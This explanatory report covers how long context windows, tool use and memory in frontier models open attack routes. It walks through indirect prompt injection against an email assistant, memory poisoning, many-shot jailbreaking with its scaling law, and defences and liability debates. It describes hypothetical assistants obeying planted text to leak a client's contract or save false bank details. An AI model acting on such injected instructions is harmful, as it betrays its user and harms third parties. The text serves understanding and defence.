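# Capability features as attack surface in frontier model releases

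## How new model features open new ways to attack

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Examples in late 2026 include Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4. Vendors, the companies that develop and release these models, sell them partly on capability features, which are additions that let a model do more. Three of these features have spread through the leading products since 2023. A longer context window lets the model take in more text at once. Tool use lets it call other software, for example to browse, send email or run code. Memory carries information from one conversation into later ones.

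All three also enlarge the attack surface, which is the set of points where an attacker can influence a system or extract something from it. An agent is a model that uses tools to pursue a task for someone. Each tool adds to what the agent can do and also to its exposure, according to *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own association.

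### One email, step by step

In a made-up case, Dana runs the office of a small building firm and has connected an AI assistant to her mailbox and calendar. A client, Mr Okafor, emails to ask whether Thursday's site visit can move to next week, and Dana tells the assistant to deal with it.

Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words, punctuation marks and spaces. The reference site AI Toolbox (2026) estimates roughly 0.555 words per token for recent Claude models, so a 200-word email comes to about 360 tokens. These go into the context window, which is the text a model can take into account at once, measured in tokens. The model can draw only on this text and what training left in its weights. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Context windows* lists the window's contents as the system prompt (standing instructions from whoever built the product), every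 message so far, documents, descriptions of the available tools, and whatever those tools return. Mr Okafor's email is therefore in the same context window as Dana's request and the product's own rules.

A language model only produces output such as text. It can't open a calendar. Engineers get around this with a program that sits between the user and the model, which Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, calls an agent wrapper. In Dana's case the loop runs like this:

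1. The wrapper sends the model Dana's request, along with a list of tools and a description of each.
2. Instead of an ordinary reply, the model produces a specially structured piece of text that names a tool, here a mailbox search. This is the tool call.
3. The wrapper recognises the structure, runs the search and adds Mr Okafor's email to the context window. It need not notify Dana.
4. The model produces a second call, to look up free slots in the calendar, and the wrapper returns them.
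5. The model produces a call that sends the reply, and then a normal message telling Dana that the visit has moved.

Developers can add a tool without retraining the model. They supply a description of the tool, and the model usually calls it correctly when it is needed.

An assistant's context window starts afresh with each conversation, so if Mr Okafor mentions in an email that he can't do mornings, the assistant loses that fact unless it saves it. *ChatGPT: Hacking Memories with Prompt Injection*, a 2024 post on the security blog Embrace The Red, showed that ChatGPT saved memories as text through a tool call, and that the product then inserted them into the system prompt of later chats. When Dana asks for a new appointment with Mr Okafor a month later, the assistant proposes an afternoon based on an email she may have forgotten.

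### No firm line between instructions and data

SQL injection is an earlier version of this problem. Many websites insert what a visitor types into a command written in SQL, the language of databases, and for years attackers typed text that the database then executed. Programmers eventually fixed this with parameterised queries, which give the database the command and the visitor's text separately so that it cannot execute the text.

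David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that language models have no mechanism for separating instructions from data. The model processes both in the same way, predicting the next token from all the tokens so far. If a recruiter asks a model to score a CV in which the candidate has hidden an instruction to approve it, the model receives both requests as text in the same context window.

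Vendors try to mark the difference by wrapping each part of the input in tags that label it as system prompt, user message or tool output, and by training models to give those labels different authority. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) examined how much of that labelling survives inside the model. They trained a classifier on a model's internal activations, using identical passages wrapped in different tags so that the classifier would learn only the effect of the tag. Then they ran it on a short conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI.

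The model's own reasoning registered as reasoning at 85 percent with the correct tags, 83 percent with no tags, and 85 percent when the researchers wrapped the whole conversation in user tags, which should have pushed the figure close to zero. The internal signal for who is speaking followed how the text sounded and hardly changed with the label. This matters in practice because, across 1,000 attempts to get an agent to leak data, the success rate rose from 2 percent where the classifier registered the least confusion to 70 percent where it registered the most.

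David C's version is a little too stark. The classifier could learn the tags, so the labels do leave some trace. When Ye and colleagues planted a plain command in a web page, it succeeded at most 2 percent of the time on every model but one (gpt-oss-20b, at 26 percent). Training does give models a tendency to resist such commands, but that is weaker than the guarantee a database engine gives, because an attacker can keep rewording the command.

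### Jailbreaks and indirect prompt injection

Jailbreaking and prompt injection both exploit this weakness, and people often confuse the two terms. Simon Willison (2024), the programmer who coined "prompt injection", complained that he kept seeing it applied to jailbreaking. He distinguishes the attacks by their target, in definitions reproduced in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*. Jailbreaking attacks the safety filters built into a model, while prompt injection attacks an application that combines a developer's trusted instructions with untrusted text.

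Jailbreaks and indirect prompt injections differ in who attacks whom, and therefore in who gets hurt. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who wants the model to do something its developer trained it to refuse, such as writing malware. In an indirect prompt injection, the user has done nothing wrong and is usually the target. An outsider plants instructions in content that the model will read for the user, such as a web page or an email, and the assistant carries them out with the user's permissions. *Not what you've signed up for* described this attack on real products as early as February 2023. Usage isn't settled, since the Frontier Model Forum also speaks of "direct" prompt injection, where the user types the hostile instructions, and that overlaps heavily with jailbreaking.

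A long context window can be used to jailbreak a model. A user can fill it with hundreds of invented exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful questions, then add a real harmful question at the end. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) reported that, with enough examples, the model tends to continue the pattern despite its safety training. A window of a few thousand tokens has little room for so many examples.

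Giving a model tools can help outside attackers. For example, a stranger could email Dana's firm a message with hidden text telling the assistant to gather confidential correspondence and forward it. An assistant that could only draft text for Dana to read would be unable to carry out those instructions.

Memory lets an attack take effect long after the assistant reads the malicious text. For example, a line in a supplier's shared document could get the assistant to save false bank details, and the user might pay an invoice to that account weeks later. Security researchers call this memory poisoning. Embrace The Red used a Google document to plant facts in ChatGPT's memory this way, though the facts were harmless.

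### Counting the paths

The features also combine, which multiplies the possible paths for an attack. Suppose Dana's assistant reads text from three sources she doesn't control: incoming email, web pages and shared documents. It can also take four actions with real consequences: send a message, change the calendar, delete a file and make a payment. Text from any source could in principle trigger any action, since it all enters the same context window. That gives 3 × 4 = 12 paths from a source to an action.

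Now the firm connects its chat channel, which outside contractors can post in, and lets the assistant run code. The new source and the new action raise the number of paths by eight, to 4 × 5 = 20. In general, adding one source and one action to a product with *m* sources and *n* actions creates *m* + *n* + 1 new paths, so the same upgrade adds more paths the more sources and actions the product already has.

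Sharing memory between sessions undoes the separation between them. Suppose Dana's firm splits the work across two sessions as a precaution. The research session reads web pages, shared documents and the chat channel, but can only change the calendar. The office session reads email and has the other four actions. This leaves (3 × 1) + (1 × 4) = 7 paths from a source to an action. If the sessions share a memory, text from either one can turn up in the other as a saved entry, which brings the count back to 20.

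Many attacks along a path will fail, and some would do little harm if they succeeded. The Frontier Model Forum ties the risk of a tool to what data it can reach, what it can change and whether it can communicate with the outside. By that standard, the path from a web page to a payment is much more worrying than the path to a calendar. The number of paths is better treated as a measure of how much someone has to check, and it multiplies even when a product team adds features one at a time.

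### From 4,000 tokens to a million

According to Anthropic, a typical context window at the start of 2023 held about 4,000 tokens, the length of a long essay. Google's *What is a long context window?* reports that Gemini's window then grew from 32,000 tokens to up to 1 million with version 1.5 Pro, initially for early testers. By April 2024 the largest windows could hold several novels, and researchers had experimented with 10 million tokens.

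Flagship context windows in late 2026 are close to the size Google announced then. The default for Claude Fable 5.2 is 1 million tokens. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists 1,050,000, with up to 922,000 for input, and AI Toolbox lists 1,048,576 for the Gemini 4 models. Price and access have changed more. Anthropic's *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6* announced in March 2026 that the company would charge the same rate per token across the whole window. Access is still uneven, since free users of the Gemini app get 32,000 tokens.

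Models also gained the ability to use tools. In 2023 OpenAI offered developers "function calling", which gets a model to produce output in a format that other software can use (Willison, 2023). ChatGPT could already browse the web that year. In 2024 Anthropic demonstrated Claude operating a desktop computer, and Willison (2024) soon relayed a report that a researcher had hijacked it with a web page.

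The 2026 products go much further. OpenAI lists ten tools for GPT-6 Astra, including web search, a code interpreter and computer control. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page, aimed at individuals as well as companies, advertises work that runs for days and lead agents that coordinate more than a thousand subagents. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026), paying users of ChatGPT Work have been able since August to set up tasks that start whenever a new Gmail message arrives. The same update let the assistant act on some websites where the user has signed in. Actions that require approval still wait for the user, but a stranger can now start such a task by sending an email while the user is away.

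By 2024, ChatGPT had a memory feature that was on by default. In June 2026, OpenAI began rolling out a version that updates its entries over time, first to paying users in the United States and later to free users (Gangwar, 2026, *ChatGPT is getting better at remembering everything about you*).

### The people involved

Besides the vendor and the user, there is the deployer, the business or person that builds the model into a product or workflow and sets its permissions. Dana's firm is both deployer and user. A hospital that installs an assistant for its staff is a deployer with many users.

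A third party is someone who neither sold nor chose the AI system but can be harmed by it. Mr Okafor is one because his messages are in Dana's mailbox. Rescorla gives a medical case with five parties: a patient, a clinic, a company whose software transcribes the consultation, the provider of that software's model, and the company that keeps the health records. The patient deals only with the clinic, but their data passes through the other three as well.

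Economists call a harm an externality when it falls on someone who had no part in the decision that caused it. If a planted instruction makes Dana's assistant forward Mr Okafor's contract to a stranger, his loss depends on the vendor's decision to release the feature and Dana's decision to connect her mailbox, and he had no part in either. Dana's own loss is harder to classify because she chose the assistant, but perhaps with no way of knowing how likely such an attack was.

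Testers can estimate those odds in advance through adversarial testing, or red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail. They usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. Vendors publish some of these results in a system card, the document that reports a model's tests and risks at release. The rate depends on both the model and the attacks the testers thought of. Six OpenAI models had let through between 0 and 4 percent of harmful requests and standard jailbreaks, but a new attack devised by Ye and colleagues succeeded at rates from 17 percent to more than 80 percent.

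## Four views on who should carry the risk

Suppose the planted instruction works, and Dana's assistant forwards Mr Okafor's contract to a stranger who uses it to underbid him. The attacker is anonymous and probably can't be made to pay, so Mr Okafor bears the loss unless the vendor or Dana's firm compensates him. People who write about AI security and liability disagree about whether either should. Some want the vendor to pay, while others would divide responsibility among everyone from the vendor to the user. Several security researchers doubt that vendors should be selling this kind of assistant yet. People who worry more about lawsuits than leaks would leave most of the matter to contracts and competition.

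### The cheapest precaution

Writers on opposite sides of this argument start from the same economic test, which puts liability on the "least cost avoider". Jack Solowey, a policy analyst at the Cato Institute, defines the term in The Regulatory Review's *AI Providers Should Not Be Liable for Users’ Securities Violations* as the party that can prevent or reduce the harm most cheaply. Making that party pay for the harm gives it a reason to prevent it.

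Suppose 100,000 small firms use the same assistant, and each year one in a thousand of them leaks a document that costs a client $20,000. The 100 leaks cause $2 million in losses, or $20 per firm. The vendor could stop them with a filter that costs $500,000 a year, or $5 per firm. Each firm could also stop its own leaks by checking every outgoing message, which would take $300 of staff time. With these made-up figures, the vendor is plainly the least cost avoider, and liability for the $2 million would make the filter worth buying.

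If no filter works, the vendor can stop the leaks only by removing the assistant's ability to send email, which each firm values at $100 a year. A firm can keep its contracts out of the assistant's reach for $10, so the firm is the least cost avoider. If the vendor had to pay for the leaks anyway, it would keep the feature, pay the $2 million and add about $20 to each firm's annual price, so Mr Okafor would get his money but the leaks would continue.

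### The vendor should pay

Herbosch (2025), in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, argues that the test usually points to the company that builds the AI. That company chooses the training data, the design and the safeguards. AI systems are so opaque that anyone else would struggle to find or repair a defect. The company can also spread the cost of precautions across all its customers through its prices.

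The *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), a model bill for US states by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, would void any contract clause that makes a deployer cover the vendor's liability. Its rationale is that only vendors can see the training data, test results and control mechanisms that determine whether a model is reasonably safe. Yet vendors routinely sign contracts that shift liability to deployers, who have little ability to test the model or make it safer.

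Under the bill, vendors, distributors and deployers whose conduct helped cause a harm would be jointly and severally liable. Mr Okafor could collect the whole sum from any one of them, and they would divide it among themselves. A court deciding whether a model was defective would consider its safeguards against jailbreaking and prompt injection, whether sufficiently independent testers had attacked it before release, and whether the vendor had tested it again after a material gain in capability or a change in how it was deployed. Adding memory to an existing assistant would plausibly count. If a vendor couldn't produce its test records, the court might infer that they were unfavourable.

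Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, goes further and wants strict liability, under which the injured person need not prove that anyone was at fault. Product law applies it to some defects. Weil draws on the rule for activities so dangerous that people who undertake them must pay for harm even when they were careful. *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a tiger. Weil's reason, given in *The limits of liability* (2024), is that developers and their customers capture most of the benefit of more capable AI while third parties bear most of the risk.

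Supporters also like that liability gives a company a financial reason to look for risks before release, when it can still do something about them (Axios, *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, 2026). The idea has backers in both American parties. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Dick Durbin, a Democrat, introduced a bill in 2025 that would treat AI systems as products, and Hawley compared them to a defective toy car (Senator Josh Hawley's office, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, 2025). In October 2026 Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would make developers liable for harm even if they had taken reasonable care (Stanciuc, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, 2026).

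None of this puts every loss on the vendor. The Future of Life Institute would exempt a vendor from liability if someone else had substantially altered the model in a way the vendor couldn't reasonably have foreseen. The vendor would have to prove that the alteration caused the harm, and ordinary fine-tuning or prompting wouldn't count. Herbosch would hold users responsible in proportion to how well they could understand the risk, so a doctor who knows an AI tool's error rate and relies on it anyway shouldn't be able to shift all the blame to the vendor. He also grants that heavy liability could delay tools that also benefit people who never buy them, such as self-driving cars that get safer with use. Weil concedes that liability alone handles public goods poorly, since these benefit people whether or not they pay for them.

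### Responsibility follows control

The best argument for sharing responsibility is that a vendor sells the same model to a florist and a hospital and may not know what either has connected to it. The large AI companies make a version of this argument through the Frontier Model Forum. The potential damage from an attack grows with the permissions an agent has, and users grant those permissions, not the vendor. The same prompt injection might do little in an agent that runs in a sandbox, a closed environment with few permissions, but could steal data through an agent with stored passwords and wide access to files.

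The Forum therefore assigns different tasks to vendors, deployers and users. Vendors should anticipate how people will deploy their models, and they have "ongoing work to do" on prompt injection and memory poisoning. Deployers should give an agent the least access it needs, run it in a sandbox, watch for odd behaviour and keep logs where appropriate. Users decide what the agent is for. This leaves open who would compensate Mr Okafor if everyone had done their tasks and the attack still worked.

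Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, and Nathan Sanders are more definite. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) argues that an AI agent acts for the person or organisation that deploys it, and that the law should treat it that way. If a company would be liable for a human employee's mistake, it should be liable for the same mistake by software. Otherwise it could escape liability by replacing its staff with software. They cite Air Canada, which told a tribunal that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and lost. By this reasoning, Dana's firm owes Mr Okafor. That doesn't necessarily clear the vendor, since the essay opens with a German ruling against Google, which both built and deployed the AI summaries at issue.

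*Delegation Rights* (2026), an economic analysis of agents that act for account holders on other companies' platforms, divides liability more finely. The agent's provider would be liable for actions outside the authorised scope, the platform for negligent security, and the account holder for fraudulent instructions or knowingly overriding warnings. Forwarding a contract to a stranger looks like an action outside the authorised scope, so the provider would probably be liable for it.

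Vendors have sometimes accepted responsibility for the model but not for the product around it. *We Need a Shared Responsibility Model for AI*, published in Security Boulevard, says that researchers at its author's company reported flaws that let outsiders steal data, exploit AI browsers and poison memories. The vendors "almost universally" replied that these were out of scope, and classed attacks on the surrounding product as social engineering or user error. Calling this expected behaviour has some logic, because an assistant whose job is to read a page and act on it is, in a sense, working when it acts on a hostile page. But if the vendor leaves a flaw for Dana to handle and she thinks the vendor is responsible for it, she won't guard against it.

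The author's remedy is to write the duties down, as cloud computing companies did when customers first moved their data onto rented servers. There the provider secures the infrastructure, while customers secure their own data, accounts and settings. For AI the split would shift with the product:

- With a ready-made assistant, the vendor would answer for the platform and its interface, and Dana for what she types in and who has access.
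- With connected tools and plug-ins, the vendor would enforce permissions and sandboxing, while Dana would vet the extensions she adds.
- If her firm built its own agent on a model, it would take on the design and the data flows, and the vendor would keep the model and its safeguards.

People who favour sharing the risk admit that users are a weak safeguard. The Frontier Model Forum warns that people may click through approval requests without reading them, which creates an illusion of oversight. According to the newsletter Secure Agentics, the UK's data protection regulator has said that making end users responsible for governance is unlikely to work in all cases. Schneier and Sanders accept a different drawback, which is that many current uses of agents may not survive if someone has to be accountable for them.

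### Some combinations should wait

People who favor liability or divided duties accept that the product will be sold. Other critics question why anyone should sell an assistant with these powers before its makers know how to secure it. Compensating Mr Okafor for a lost job can't make a leaked medical record private again.

Sander Schulhoff ran HackAPrompt, a competition that collected more than 600,000 attacks on language models. In *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit*, he argues that engineers who patch a model can't be almost certain the flaw is gone, as they can with an ordinary bug. He describes an AI browser whose maker announced a fix, heard that the flaw remained, and announced another fix that also failed. He thinks the company couldn't have fixed the flaw without removing much of what the browser did.

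According to Evron's summary in *Are AI Agents Compromised By Design?*, Schneier and Barath Raghavan argue that an AI agent can be only two of fast, smart and secure, and that integrity has to be built in from the start. This fits Schneier's view that deployers should be liable, because a company that has to pay for an agent's mistakes has good reason to wait for a sounder design.

Critics worry most about the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside, which some practitioners call the "lethal trifecta". Willison (2025), in *Why AI systems might never be secure*, relays The Economist's complaint that the industry was releasing tools with all three built in when it should have been securing its systems. If Dana's assistant lacked any one of them, the attacker could not steal the contract by email.

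How far to take this is less clear. The Frontier Model Forum mentions a ban on combining all three as one proposed mitigation, useful in higher-risk settings, and leaves the choice to deployers. Schulhoff urges great care with powerful agents but tells companies to keep using AI. The strict form of the position would forbid vendors from offering the combination at all, and the case for it is strongest if the flaw is permanent and the harm serious.

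That second condition was the weak point in 2025. Willison said that September that nobody had yet lost millions of dollars to such an attack, though he thought someone eventually would. Schulhoff estimates that resistance to these attacks is not a concern in 99 percent of deployments. An attacker can steal little from a chatbot without tools, and sandboxing protects an agent that only runs code. Most of the prompt injection vulnerabilities he sees come from lapses in ordinary security, which partly supports those who stress the deployer's duties.

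Restrictions also make an assistant less useful. If Dana's assistant could read email only from approved senders, it would miss the first enquiry from every new client. If it could write only to approved recipients, she would have to answer those enquiries herself.

### Contracts, competition and reputation

Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, credits much of American innovation to limits on liability. Vaccines, rocket launches and internet platforms all had some form of legal protection, and software makers have mostly avoided lawsuits by disclaiming responsibility in their terms of service. In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, he warns that lawsuits could halt that innovation.

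Ball proposes instead that AI systems acting for the vendor and the customer negotiate contract terms for each use, based on estimates of its risk. A vendor might offer a florist generous cover and a hospital much less. Vendors would compete on these terms, and those that joined the scheme would be shielded from tort claims, which are lawsuits over harm that don't depend on a contract. Ball supports the idea by pointing out that cloud companies already indemnify customers for low-risk uses. Vendors also have reputations to protect, since one whose assistant leaks contracts will find it harder to sell to the next building firm.

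Solowey uses the least-cost test to reach the opposite answer from Herbosch's. A broker that uses a general AI model has a compliance department and knows what it is doing with the model. Even for an individual, legal advice on one known activity costs less than a vendor's programme to prevent every possible violation. People would still sue the vendor because it has more money, and it would end up paying in place of those directly responsible. Solowey quotes the economist Tyler Cowen, who thinks AI companies would probably go bankrupt if they were fully liable for everything their models produce.

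That argument suits jailbreaks and other misuse better than prompt injection. In Solowey's cases, the user breaks the law or at least directs the activity that breaks it. Dana only asked her assistant to reschedule a visit, and no compliance department would have told her that the next email contained hidden text.

People on this side often raise the effect on smaller companies. Kevin Frazier, of the University of Texas School of Law, fears that a patchwork of state liability rules would stifle innovation and disadvantage smaller developers, according to Weil's reply to him, *The Case for AI Liability* (2025). Weil says Frazier also thinks the norms of AI are too young for courts to apply. *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), in the magazine Reason, argued that Hawley's bills would set back American AI and the economy. Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed a narrower bill that would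 protect developers, on certain conditions, when licensed professionals use their products, PYMNTS reported.

Solowey concedes that making one party clearly liable would save the courts time and money. Ball concedes much more. He doubts that AI should keep software's old immunity, says his contracts wouldn't cover catastrophes, and raises the case of a prompt injection that costs a third party money. His scheme could include terms to compensate such people. A reader replied that the main question was what a negligent developer owes an injured stranger when the two have no contract. Mr Okafor is in that position, and Dana's software and the vendor's would agree on what his losses were worth without him.

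### Where they part

Much of the disagreement depends on whether anyone can remove the weaknesses without removing the features. Liability gives vendors a reason to adopt an affordable fix. Without such a fix, liability works more like a charge on the feature, as in the example of the useless filter, and the case for withholding the feature gets stronger. Schulhoff sees no promising line of defence. The Frontier Model Forum says companies are pursuing defences at several layers, and it stresses limits outside the model that no injected text can override.

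The camps also disagree about whether vendors test too little. Herbosch explains that a profit-seeking company will skip a precaution if it expects claims to cost less than the precaution. Contracts that push claims onto deployers make that more likely. Defenders of the market would add lost customers to the cost of skipping it. Outsiders can't easily tell how much testing is enough because, as the Forum acknowledges, many problems in agent security still lack standard tests.

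Who carries the risk in practice is a separate question from who should. Secure Agentics reads Anthropic's commercial terms as requiring customers to judge whether outputs are fit for use and to cover the company against claims arising from them. It finds OpenAI's terms comparable. Ball would not object to such terms if customers got a fair price for taking on the risk. But terms of service don't show what happened after actual attacks, or whether third parties were compensated.

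Finally, people who agree that vendors should pay disagree about what the law should do. Stanciuc reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, prefer existing liability law to new rules. Marcus (2026), in *Liability, regulation, and AI’s new false dichotomy*, also wants companies to be liable but doesn't see that as an argument against regulation. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see lawsuits as a way to fill the gap until regulation arrives. Weil (2024) rejects that view in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*. European politicians are reopening the question after the EU withdrew its proposed AI liability directive.

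Courts may rule on who carries the risk before any of these views is adopted. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that judges who see AI as socially useful are unlikely to impose strict liability under current law. Injured people would then have to show that a company was negligent, for instance in how it tested its model. He thinks even this could push companies towards stronger testing, as it has in computer security. Rules requiring tests before release would apply whether or not anyone sued, but would help only if the tests found the attacks that matter.

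## Long context windows: many-shot jailbreaking and unreliable refusals

Of the three features, the long context window is open to the best-measured attack, many-shot jailbreaking. Anthropic described it in April 2024, after privately briefing other AI developers, and its researchers found a formula for how the attack becomes more effective as the prompt gets longer. The surest defence would be a shorter window, but the company wanted users to keep the benefits of long inputs. Researchers have since looked for defences with fewer drawbacks. They have also found that length can make a model's refusals unreliable even when the text contains no harmful examples.

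### Learning from bad examples

Language models pick up patterns from the text in their prompts. If a prompt lists twenty English words with their French translations and ends with another English word, the model will usually supply the French, even without an instruction to translate. Researchers call this in-context learning. It doesn't change the model's weights, so the effect lasts only as long as the examples stay in the context window. Many-shot jailbreaking exploits this ability with a prompt containing many examples of an assistant complying with requests that the model would otherwise refuse.

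Anthropic's researchers generated the examples with a "helpful-only" model, trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. They shuffled the question-and-answer pairs and sent them in one message with the final question. Some final questions were requests for help with weapons or disinformation. Others came from a yes-or-no questionnaire about traits such as psychopathy, and others were innocent questions that a jailbroken model would answer with an insult.

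Five examples had no effect on Claude 2.0, while 256 worked consistently. The share of harmful answers to the misuse requests was still rising when the prompts reached almost 70,000 tokens. On the questionnaire, about 128 examples were enough for every model tested: Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. The examples didn't have to match the final question, provided they were varied. For questions about deception, a mixture of every other kind of misuse worked, but examples of discrimination alone failed. An attacker could therefore ask for dangerous knowledge without already having similar material for the examples.

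These figures are history. All five models date from 2023, and the numbers say little about what vendors sell now.

The basic attack also needed access to the API, through which developers' software sends text to a model, because ChatGPT and Claude's website didn't let users insert an invented conversation history. That may have been a weak barrier, since the attack still worked when the researchers replaced the usual speaker labels with other words.

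### The power law

Counting successes is a crude measure when an attack rarely works. The researchers instead looked at the probability that the model assigned to a harmful answer, which they could follow even when it was tiny. It fitted this law:

−E[log P(harmful response)] = C · n^(−α) + K

- P(harmful response) is the probability that the model gives a particular harmful answer after reading the examples. Log is the natural logarithm and E is the average over many questions. With the minus sign in front, the left side is zero when the harmful answer is certain, and it grows as that answer becomes less likely.
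- n is the number of examples.
- C sets the height of the curve. If K is zero, C is the model's resistance after one example.
- α, the exponent, sets how fast resistance falls as the examples accumulate.
- K is the resistance that remains however many examples the attacker adds.

For a made-up model with K = 0, α = 0.5 and C = 8, and a one-word harmful answer, the left side is 8/√n.

| Examples (n) | Left side | Matching probability |
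|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.03% |
| 4 | 4 | 2% |
| 16 | 2 | 14% |
| 64 | 1 | 37% |
| 256 | 0.5 | 61% |

Halving the left side always takes four times as many examples. If each example uses 250 tokens, the 4,000-token window of early 2023 had room for 16, and a million-token window has room for 4,000. That increase alone raises the probability from 14 percent to 88 percent.

Now suppose the vendor trains the model to resist more strongly, and C rises by half to 12. To reach the same 61 percent, an attacker needs 576 examples, 2.25 times as many as before. At 250 tokens each, that is 144,000 tokens, which fits easily in a current flagship's window. If the training had instead halved α to 0.25 and left C at 8, the attacker would need 65,536 examples, or about 16 million tokens, far more than any flagship window described so far can hold.

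Raising C can do more than this when α is small. Multiplying C by 1.5 multiplies the number of examples needed by 1.5^(1/α), so at α = 0.1 the attacker needs 58 times as many. Anthropic's researchers acknowledged that this might be enough for a product with a limited window, but they also found that combining the examples with a second jailbreak technique could undo some of the gain. Raising K would also help, because at K = 3 the matching probability could never pass 5 percent.

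The same kind of curve fitted harmless tasks such as trivia questions, and larger models in the Claude 2.0 family tended to have higher exponents. The attack therefore seems to use the same ability that lets a model learn a firm's invoice format from a few samples. A defence that weakened this ability across the board would make the model less useful to ordinary users.

### Defences since 2024

The training that Anthropic tried in 2024 left the exponent roughly unchanged. Ordinary safety training made a harmful answer less likely when the prompt held few examples, but adding more eroded the resistance as fast as before. Anthropic then trained the model on the attack itself, using prompts with up to ten harmful examples followed by a harmless reply, and tested it with up to 30. This had much the same effect and, in the company's words, "merely delayed" the jailbreak.

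Changing the prompt before it reached the model worked better. With 205 examples and questions about deception, the attack succeeded 61 percent of the time. Adding sample refusals to the start of the prompt lowered that only to 54 percent, but adding written warnings before and after the prompt lowered it to 2 percent. Anthropic's public summary groups this result with methods that classify and modify prompts, but in the paper the drop came from the warnings, without a classifier. The team did not yet know how the warnings would affect ordinary use.

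In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) got a different result from training. (Panickssery had also worked on the 2024 paper.) They fine-tuned the model on about 4,000 examples, including ordinary conversations and many-shot attacks that ended in a proper response. They combined this with input sanitization, in which the model's host strips genuine speaker tags from the user's text, so an attacker has to invent imitations. With both measures, the downward slope disappeared on three of the four test sets and became shallower on the fourth. Fine-tuning nearly eliminated jailbreaks at the longest prompts they tested, up to 48 examples, and the model also refused fewer harmless requests.

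The two findings may not conflict. The 2024 team trained on attacks of up to ten examples, while Ackerman and Panickssery trained on attacks of 8 to 65 in 2025, so the second model had more chance to learn that a long run of bad examples doesn't change what it should do. But the later test used only one small model, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 with a window of 8,192 tokens. On the test set where the slope survived, Ackerman and Panickssery projected that jailbreaks would begin again at roughly 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens, and flagship windows are now about thirty times that length.

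In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that as the number of jailbreak examples rose from one to 16, a model's internal representation of the same harmful question moved from the region typical of harmful prompts to the region typical of harmless ones. To reverse this shift without changing the model, they added one fixed harmful question and its refusal after the user's text.

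On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, this cut the success rate of many-shot jailbreaking from 63.5 to 4.2 percent for the small Llama model and from 10.2 to 4.5 percent for GPT-4o. (The paper gives 63.5 percent as the rate for 32 examples in one place and for 64 in another.) The rate stayed at about 4 percent or lower on the four models tested with up to 256 examples. Most of the reduction depended on the refusal's position. With the same refusal at the start of the prompt, the Llama model's rate was still 58 percent, which probably explains why Anthropic's sample refusals did so little.

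Both vendors and deployers could use this defence, because it only adds text to the prompt. It added about a twentieth of a second per query on the Llama model and hardly increased refusals of harmless requests. However, all four attacks in the main tests predate the defence. Someone who knew about the extra refusal might write examples that prepared the model to disregard it.

### How newer models fare

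Plain many-shot attacks do much worse on most later models. Chen and colleagues tested models without added defences and succeeded about 10 percent of the time against GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro with 32 examples. With 256 examples, they succeeded 10.7 percent of the time against Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12.1 percent against DeepSeek-V3. They also tried *PANDAS*, a 2025 refinement that chooses examples to suit the topic and adds approving remarks. On a second benchmark, it raised the success rate against the small Llama model from 75 to 96 percent but barely helped against GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks that developed over several turns of conversation succeeded against those two models on 89 to 100 percent of the same benchmark's requests.

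Extra thinking time seems to help models resist many-shot attacks. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025) tested these attacks on reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. For an attack of fixed size, the success rate tended towards zero as the model used more computation. The decline wasn't always steady, and in one test the rate rose before it fell.

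The evidence on the 2026 models is less direct. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), Nicola Franco of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence tested six fixed disguises for harmful requests, including a short run of examples. Across nearly 47,000 attempts on each model, the six together succeeded 0.17 percent of the time against Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.04 percent against Claude Fable 5. Attacks in which a second model rewrote the request after each refusal succeeded 8.5 and 5.0 percent of the time, respectively. These attacks succeeded 8.8 percent of the time against the newer Fable 5.1, but Franco didn't test the fixed disguises on that model.

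A shorter, related attack that prepares the model with an invented conversation has done better. In *ContextualJailbreak* (2026), it succeeded on 70 percent of 40 requests to GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and on 17.5 percent with Claude Opus 4.7. Those figures count responses that scored at least four out of five for harm. If only fives count, the success rate drops to 17.5 percent for GPT-5 and 7.5 percent for Opus 4.7.

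Such swings make it risky to compare rates across studies. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) scored one family of attacks at 96.0 percent when they searched the responses for keywords, and at 2.7 percent when a language model judged the content. None of the tests here gave Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 4 hundreds of examples. Based on results from their predecessors, the plain attack probably fails most of the time, and a determined attacker would do better with a method that adapts to refusals.

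### Length without harmful examples

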